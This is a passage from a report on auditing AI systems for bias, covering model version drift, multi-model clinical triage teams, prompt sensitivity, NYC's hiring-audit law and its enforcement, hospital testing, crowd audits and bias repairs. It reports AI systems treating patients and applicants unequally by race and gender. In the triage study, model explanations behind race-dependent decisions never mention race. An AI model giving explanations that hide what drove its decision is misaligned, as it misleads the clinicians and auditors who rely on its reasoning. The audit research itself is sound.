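In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, with an identical prompt, the gap was €13,000, and an earlier preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between individual names, no single change remained significant after correction. The preference for women hardly changed, so the 2025 audit's finding on gender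 still roughly held.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say why the answers changed. Facchini's 2025 records do not show which version of the model responded, and OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect a model's output. Compression is one change that can alter bias, though there is no evidence that OpenAI compressed GPT-4.1. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), one method of compressing a small model cut its biased answers by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the prompt, but also made it decline too many questions.

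A company that loses access to a model will often switch to its successor. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,000 more. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have reported a large improvement, although the total advantage had more than doubled.

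Some of the changes may be ordinary variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's university preference fell from a d of 0.34 to 0.17 in the five weeks between the last two rounds. But it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini retested each model only once after five weeks, too few times to show how much a model's results normally vary.

### How much notice providers give

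Facchini also compared what companies promise before withdrawing a standard model with what they did.

| Company | Stated notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
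| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. All of these notice periods are shorter than the year for which New York City accepts an audit of hiring software, and no contract Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in its changelog, which a hospital's audit team might never read.

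Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed date, and testing several of a provider's models to see which biases they share. This is practical for matched-input tests, since one run of 5,400 calls to Claude took just over an hour. Outcome audits are much slower, and a clinic that needs months of patient messages to detect a difference may get its answer after the provider has replaced the model. A deployer can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and choosing when to change versions.

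### Teams of models

Developers increasingly build clinical systems in which several copies of a model discuss a patient before deciding, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested how these discussions affect bias. They wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in a word for the patient's race.

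Wang and colleagues had five copies of a model each choose a triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In each of two rounds, the copies received some or all of the others' answers and revised their own. A final call to the model then made the decision. The researchers tested five models and four team structures. The copies either all received each other's answers or communicated around a ring, along a chain or through a central copy.

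Each of the 20 combinations ran three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team gave Black patients more urgent triage on average than white patients, and in the other three there was no gap. Across the combinations, the average gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 equals moving 50 more patients in every 1,000 up one level, which could affect who waits longest in a busy department.

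One case shows why checking records one at a time cannot reveal the gap. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a medical procedure.

| Stage | Five answers for the white patient | Five answers for the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| After one round | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Team's decision | 3 | 2 |

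A doctor reviewing either record would see that the team agreed unanimously on a defensible decision. The difference is visible only when someone compares the two versions, and a hospital has only one version of a real patient's record. Asking the models for explanations doesn't reveal the difference either. When Wang and colleagues had two of the models explain their answers, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race.

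Testing accuracy by group would also miss the gap, because the teams were about equally accurate for Black and white patients in the 60 cases with a recorded triage level.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose a cross-version audit. This matched-input test runs each version of a case through the hospital's whole installed system, rather than through one model inside it, and compares the final decisions.

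Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence that discussion fails to remove bias than that it worsens it. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 of a level both before discussion and in the final decision. They emphasise that every model had at least one structure that amplified its gap. But the gap in Mistral's answers before any discussion ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. The structure could not have affected those answers, so chance alone can produce differences as large as those they attribute to structure.

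### Repairing the team

Telling the final model to ignore race, or removing race from the description it received, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. The triage levels it received from the other copies already reflected the patient's race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues had more success with an ensemble in which each of the five copies read a different version of the case: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no race given. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and white versions was 67 to 94% smaller than the original team's gap. In a chain, where each copy read only the previous one's answer, the gap remained or widened.

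These percentages describe disagreement within the ensemble. The final model reads a description without race, so the ensemble gives the same decision whatever the patient's race label. Removing race from the description before any copy reads it is a simpler way to get this result, and it was about as accurate in the same experiment. The ensemble might be more useful when other details in a record suggest the patient's race, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

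### Different wording

An auditor usually tests a few prompts, and the deployer may later use a different one. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested how much a change of prompt matters. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changed the names, pronouns and other signs of identity, and had eight LLMs rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white ones.

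The researchers then created four new wordings by having a model translate the prompt into another language and back. In other checks, they left out the interview transcripts, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, but they ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

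The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a later version of the study, which tested 11 models and found similar results. It concludes that the bias probably comes from the models' training rather than from a particular prompt. The published paper, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the cause may be training intended to correct bias.

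Other hiring experiments gave less stable results. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants. The models often favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the ranking of the groups changed with the prompt.

The size of a bias can change a lot even when its direction stays the same. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) measures how far models rely on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer to a question. Across three wordings of the English prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's bias score ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, where zero means no bias. If a regulator set a limit of 0.3, the same model could pass or fail depending on the wording.

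Part of the variation between equivalent wordings would occur even if the wording stayed the same. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), the outcome changed for 10.5% of test items across three equivalent wordings and for 6.3% when one wording was sent three times.

In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, rewording the prompt changed the ratings of Black applicants relative to white ones by only 0.01 points when names were compared on the same applications. They had first measured a drop of 0.32 points, but then discovered that their sampling had given the Black names weaker applications. The order of applicants had a clearer effect, with those listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

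The deployer's rating cut-off can matter as much as the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues found that, among the real applicants, Black and Hispanic people received the top rating more often than white people. If the employer also interviewed people rated 4, white applicants would be selected more often. The estimates are imprecise, but they show how an audit at one cut-off could be wrong about which group is selected more often at another.

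### Different tasks

Some biases carry over to new settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when assessing Japanese résumés for Japanese companies, as earlier studies had found in Western settings. But a company can't assume that the fairest model for one job will be the fairest for another.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on 12 datasets covering nine uses, including medicine, law, education and translation. The table shows results for five of the models. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean less bias.

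| Model | Medical exam questions | Human rights cases | Educational content | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

Of the eight models, o4-mini ranked second on the medical questions and seventh in education, while Llama 3.2 3B ranked last on the medical questions and first in education. Llama's high score in law is less impressive than it looks, because the Llama models were much less accurate than the commercial ones on those cases, and a model that performs badly for everyone can have a small gap between groups.

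Mekky and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are fairer in medicine but less fair in education. They tested only one reasoning model, o4-mini, so the evidence is thin. Results also varied within one field. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental health dataset and 0.65 on another, so an audit of "mental health" may not apply to a particular mental health tool.

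A single overall score would hide these differences. Mekky and colleagues calculate one that counts medicine, law, hiring and mental health three times as heavily as news summaries and chatbots. They report that this weighting substantially changes the ranking, but an unweighted average of their 12 published scores puts the top five models in almost the same order. The choice of tasks therefore seems to matter more than the weights.

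### Tools that write free text

Most of these tests ask for a number or a choice, but many clinical tools write summaries or draft replies to patients. An auditor of such a tool has to decide what counts as a worse answer. The difference is easy to score when a drafting tool tells one patient to "come in today" and another to "call if it gets worse", but harder when both replies give the same advice and one explains it less clearly.

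People can judge a sample of replies, but these tools produce too much text for thorough human review to be practical, according to Ansari, Fanous and colleagues in *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*. They propose using LLMs as auditors, but an LLM auditor's verdicts can also depend on how its instructions are worded. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two LLM judges the same ten questions with two equivalent sets of instructions, the majority verdict changed for several questions.

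A hospital could have clinicians score a few hundred pairs of replies without knowing the patients' identities, then check how often the LLM judge agrees with them for each patient group. If the judge scores replies in Spanish lower than the clinicians do, the audit will show a gap that the drafting tool did not cause. The hospital should repeat this check whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions.

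### What an audit report should state

Readers can tell whether an audit covers their own system only if the report describes the test in detail. The table gives an invented example for a hospital's triage assistant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Five copies of a named model version and one final call, with all prompts and settings attached |
| Dates | 10–12 March, three runs |
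| Cases | 400 adult emergency records from this hospital, in English |
| Comparison | Identical records labelled Black or white |
| Result | Black patients triaged 0.04 of a level more urgently (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07) |
| Background variation | 6% of decisions changed when the auditor sent an identical record again |
| Not tested | Children, other languages, indirect signs of race, what staff do with the advice |
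| When to repeat | After any change to the model, prompts, team structure or patients served |

A report that said only "The triage assistant passed a bias audit" would leave out nearly all of this. If the audit found no gap, the report would also need to state the smallest gap the audit could have detected, since a test that could detect only gaps of 0.2 of a level or more would miss every gap that Wang and colleagues found. Storing the model version with each decision keeps researchers who later study outcomes from unknowingly averaging two models with different biases.

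## Who carries out checks in practice, and what they catch

Few organisations have to publish an audit of their AI systems. The best-studied exception is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias.

The law matters beyond hiring because hospitals, courts and schools, like these employers, usually buy tools from a vendor that keeps the model and much of the data. They also decide for themselves how far staff rely on a score. Medicine, criminal justice and education don't seem to have a comparable collection of mandatory bias audits, so the hiring audits are the best evidence of what happens when a law requires them.

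### What Local Law 144 asks for

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a bias audit of each tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

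The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, from which these rows come.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only Native American women have a ratio below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, and the rules let an auditor leave out any group below 2%. Leaving them out is defensible because there are only 17 of them, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But because the limit is a percentage, an auditor with pooled data on 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people to distinguish a selection rate of 20% from one of 25%.

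For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above it. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the interview rates are 7% for men and 3% for women. The ratio between those rates is 0.43, but the required calculation doesn't include it.

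The employer or the vendor pays for the audit. The independence rules bar auditors from having a stake in either company, but they let the company under audit choose its auditor. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but each employer remains responsible for having an audit.

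Local Law 144 sets no failing result for an audit, and DCWP says the law requires no specific action after a bad one, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and comply fully, but using a tool without an audit is a violation even if the tool is perfectly fair. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use is a separate violation.

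### Searching for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would, in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
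|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover it, or might not have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, have an audit it prefers not to publish, or have posted one where the students didn't find it. It might also send its notices by email, which the law allows. Only some of these explanations involve a breach, and nobody outside the company can tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

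The second explanation seems common. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same model on similar applicants, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight needs an audit. A hospital or court could make the same argument about almost any risk score, because a doctor or judge nominally makes the decision.

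HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, published an audit of its plagiarism detector that does not determine whether the law covers the tool.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that arrive only after an application. Still, a job seeker is unlikely to do better than a trained student with half an hour, and the law depends on job seekers finding this information.

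### Why nearly every published result looks good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This may not mean that most hiring tools are fair by this measure, because auditors interviewed by Lara Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't publish the audit.

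Employers have a reason not to publish unfavorable audits. The theoretical maximum penalty for using one tool all year without complying is about $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the people suing. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

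At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no one has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

### What the audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

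Gerchick and colleagues identified missing demographic data as one of the most serious problems. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors from inferring it, so auditors count these applicants but leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools that seem to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once the missing applicants are accounted for.

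In the city's own example, 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. Among those whose race is known, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. If just 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and none were white, the ratio would fall below 0.8. The missing people could also raise the ratio, and a reader of the audit can't tell which way they would move it.

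The 2% rule removes more impact ratios. In the audits that Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the ratios under the rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 25% of women, while another selects 25% of men and 50% of women, and both have the same number of male applicants and the same number of female applicants. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits were often unclear about how they had combined data. Other audits used "test data", which didn't come from real use of the tool and for which the city sets no standards.

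Employers and auditors often posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last, overwriting it. There is no official archive, so checking whether a tool has improved requires a saved copy of the earlier audit. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies and published the data.

### What the city caught

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

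Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential breaches involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. No court has ruled on these breaches, and one company could account for several. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed the 32 companies in the sample as having published an audit. The sample therefore excluded employers that used a tool and published nothing, which is the simplest way to break the law.

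DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and received two in two years (Hoodline, *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog*, 2026). Some complaints may not have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's 311 helpline, only three were put through to DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. With so few calls, the true share that got through could have been anywhere from about 5% to 57%, which would be poor even at the top of the range.

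A better helpline alone would probably not have produced many more complaints. DCWP asks people for the tool's name and type, which applicants who never received a notice are unlikely to know. Rejected applicants also cannot see how the tool treated everyone else. DCWP passes discrimination claims to the city's human rights commission, because DCWP's own job is to check for audits and notices.

In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A lack of expertise and resources doesn't fully explain the result, since the Comptroller also found that staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

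DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to improve complaint handling and review audits more closely. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Those refusals matter most, because the department based its view that there were few violations partly on the low number of complaints.

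### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since taken a tougher line. Samuel Levine, former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) identifies hidden fees and subscription "traps" as the new leadership's first priorities. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use.

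Most of the action WilmerHale describes still concerns pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the council also ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. But no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026, so there is little evidence yet that the new approach is being applied to hiring tools.

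### Which hospitals test their models

US hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to test the predictive models they use. Paige Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used such models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had tested them for bias. So about 36% of all the hospitals surveyed used predictive models without reporting a local test for bias.

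Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital is more likely to install the model that comes with its records software and never check it. This is worrying because its patients may also differ most from those in the developer's data, and a vendor's national test would not reveal that the model works poorly for them.

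The federal office for health information technology reported higher figures from the 2024 survey, with about four in five users testing for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals may have improved, but part of the rise may come from how each analysis counted hospitals that test only some of their models. Small, rural and independent hospitals still lagged.

All these figures are self-reported, and "tested for bias" can mean many different things. A hospital could say yes after comparing one model's accuracy for men and women. The biased care score would have passed even a careful test of how well it predicted cost for each race. The surveys therefore show which hospitals report testing for bias, but provide little evidence of how many biased tools they catch.

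### Schools, courts and platforms

No national survey seems to track how many of their AI products US schools have tested for bias. Surveys track how many teachers use AI, which is easier to measure. A district that buys a feedback tool would need to test it with its own students and essays, and few districts employ anyone to do that.

Courts have a longer record with risk scores, but it consists of studies of particular tools, not counts of the courts that check them. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed research on 19 risk tools used in American corrections. Most had been examined in only one or two studies, often by the people who had developed them. That review is old, and there seems to be no current figure for the share of courts that test a tool on local defendants and compare the results by race.

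An audit of public agencies in New York gives some idea of what such a count might find. The state Comptroller examined four agencies, including the prison service, and reported in April 2025 that none regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias. Werner (2025) describes the findings in *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, written for a company that sells AI audits for accuracy or bias. The state uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, according to Government Technology, so errors with particular accents could matter there. The motor vehicles department disputed part of the audit and said it had documented procedures for testing accuracy.

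New York City's agencies had similar gaps. According to City & State (2026), a follow-up review in August 2026 found that risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But without a complete inventory, nobody can calculate what share of the city's tools has been tested.

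Platforms hold the most data, and they publish more of it because EU law requires the largest ones to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These reports could reveal that a filter works poorly in Maltese. The requirement doesn't cover Burmese, Swahili or differences between dialects, and there seems to be no industry-wide figure for how many platforms test for those.

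### When users notice the problem

Where no one has to audit a system, users sometimes test it themselves. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping often seemed to choose white faces over Black ones, and posted test images to show it. Twitter then ran a larger test, which found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. The company largely stopped cropping photos automatically the next year.

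The users were right about the direction of the bias, but the examples they shared suggested a much larger effect than Twitter measured. People post surprising results and ignore dull ones, so a collection of posts can show that a problem deserves a test but not how common it is. This kind of public checking also works best when anyone can see the fault, as with a cropped photo. A patient can't see who else received a higher care score.

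In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues tried to organise this kind of scrutiny for everyday choices made by AI agents, such as whether to book childcare through a website or by text message. A program used a US time-use survey to generate scenarios, each with two reasonable options. GPT-5.4 then played 20 people from each of several groups, defined by race, gender identity or politics, and chose an option for each person.

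The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly, and allowed up to three new attempts if they didn't. This produced 506 cases from 804 combinations of activity and type of group. Repeated attempts produce false alarms, but if the model treated every group alike, four tries at the 5% level would yield at most about 150, so most of the 506 cases are probably real. When the researchers reran 306 of them on two other models, the groups' choices followed the same order more than 92% of the time.

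Some patterns recurred across unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander characters more often chose informal channels over forms and apps. An agent that did this for a real user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, which could leave the user without a written record if something went wrong. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, and all made their own name tags rather than take printed ones.

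The crowd judged these cases only after the program had found them. Five hundred American adults compared them in pairs, making 8,010 choices about which case deserved a review more urgently. On pairs that the researchers showed repeatedly, two people made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Taken together, though, the choices identified 70 cases as clearly more or less urgent, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers.

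Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions and cases where every member of a group chose the same way. They paid little attention to the size of a gap, except between political groups. Their priorities provide useful information that an impact ratio can't, since a small gap in medical decisions may matter more than a large one in name tags.

But people also excused stereotypes they believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI made women look scared, while another thought the choice "definitely fits". Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall. A company that fixed only the cases ranked highest would leave some stereotypes in place, so Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views and recruiting people from the groups concerned. They also warn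 that the atlas doesn't show how common these biases are or whether they harm anyone, because the characters were invented and the agents were not products in use.

### Complaints and incident databases

Complaints have an advantage over any simulation because they come from real users and real harm. Counting them can also reveal a pattern. No single court case over a Dutch student's grant showed discrimination, but journalists found a pattern when they counted the cases.

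Incident databases collect such cases. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, relies largely on news reports. It tends to capture events like the arrest of the Palestinian worker whose "good morning" Facebook mistranslated, where one person was obviously harmed and a newspaper reported it. It is much less likely to include a voice assistant that fails for a few thousand people with dysarthria, most of whom stop using it and tell no one.

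Medicine has a more formal system, in which manufacturers and hospitals report faulty devices to the FDA. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Most involved faults such as poor-quality input images. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Testing a model on its own would miss such mistakes, so even a small number of these reports is valuable.

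Incident reports are far less useful for finding bias. A report that a device missed one woman's tumour doesn't show whether it misses more tumours in women than in men. To find out, a regulator would need to know how many women and men the device examined, how many had tumours, and how often hospitals report mistakes for each group. If a database holds 30 reports of bad translations from Arabic and three from Burmese, the Burmese system may be better, or it may have fewer users and nobody checking its work.

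## Evidence on which repairs work

Finding a biased system helps people only if someone then repairs or withdraws it. To show that a repair worked, researchers have to measure the gap between groups before and after it, preferably on people whose data was not used in the repair. They have tested few repairs this way, and some of those made the system less accurate or helped one group while harming another.

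### Changing the target or the formula

Changing what a model predicts can greatly reduce bias. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients under the American care score, which predicted cost. Predicting a mix of health and cost instead cut that gap by 84%, although the change was tested only on past data.

A repair to the formulas for estimating kidney function has reached patients. These formulas are simple arithmetic, not AI models, but they used race in a way that a model also could. They use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For two decades, the standard US formulas multiplied the estimate by 1.16 to 1.21 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the original studies had better kidney function at the same creatinine level.

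This delayed transplants for Black patients. In the US, patients who are not on dialysis start to earn waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If the formula gave a white patient 18, it gave a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result about 21, so only the white patient started to earn waiting time.

In 2021 two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that leaves out race. In 2022 the national transplant network banned the use of race-based formulas for its waiting list. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients who should have qualified earlier and to backdate their waiting time. By mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, the Associated Press reported.

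The new formula changed the direction of the error for Black patients but hardly reduced its size, and it increased the error for everyone else. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the formula, reported in 2021 that the old one typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups.

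Underestimating a patient's kidney function lets their waiting time for a transplant start earlier, so Black patients benefit from the change. But the number of kidneys stayed the same, so moving some patients up the list moved others down, which is fair if the old order was wrong. The correction came too late for patients who had already died, and the 14,300 figure doesn't measure how many people got a kidney sooner.

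### Better data and public pressure: Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The usual test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so the two researchers built their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. All three programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

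Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
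|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about six months of getting the results. The repairs did not lower overall accuracy from its 2017 level, when the companies' error rates were between 6% and 12%. IBM and Microsoft cited more varied training data, but neither published enough detail to show how much of the improvement came from it.

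The comparison suggests that naming companies pushes them to improve, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as much. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose them at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's 22.5% error rate is more surprising given that response, and suggests that a company's public interest in bias is a poor guide to how well its product works.

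The error rate a company reports also depends on which answers it counts. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only the answers that its program was at least 99% sure of. The follow-up found an error rate of 17%.

The repair also applied only to guessing a person's sex, whereas police use these products to recognise people, which is a different task. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. Many of them, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A company can therefore fix the fault that an audit has publicised and leave a more dangerous one in place.

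Improving a dataset can also harm the people in it. IBM later built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people pictured.

### Changing how a model learns

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* reported that a new training method narrowed gaps in missed diagnoses without making the model less accurate. The report summarises a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* that first appeared as a preprint, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025).

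The method applies to models that compare a medical image with written descriptions of possible diagnoses. During training, it measures how much better each image matches the correct description than the closest wrong one. It then penalises the model if the distribution of these margins differs across groups, such as young women and older men. The developer needs to know patients' age, sex or race for training, but the hospital doesn't need to enter them when it uses the model.

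The table compares ordinary training with the new method. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of ill patients the model detects. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the gap calculated from the paper's counts of missed cases.

| Test | Reported gap | AUC | Gap calculated from missed cases |
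|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 50 → 26 points | 0.94 → 0.97 | 28 → 20 points |
| Skin cancer, separate image collection | 23 → 15 points | 0.77 → 0.76 | – |
| Glaucoma, an eye disease | 41 → 31 points | 0.71 → 0.72 | 30 → 32 points |

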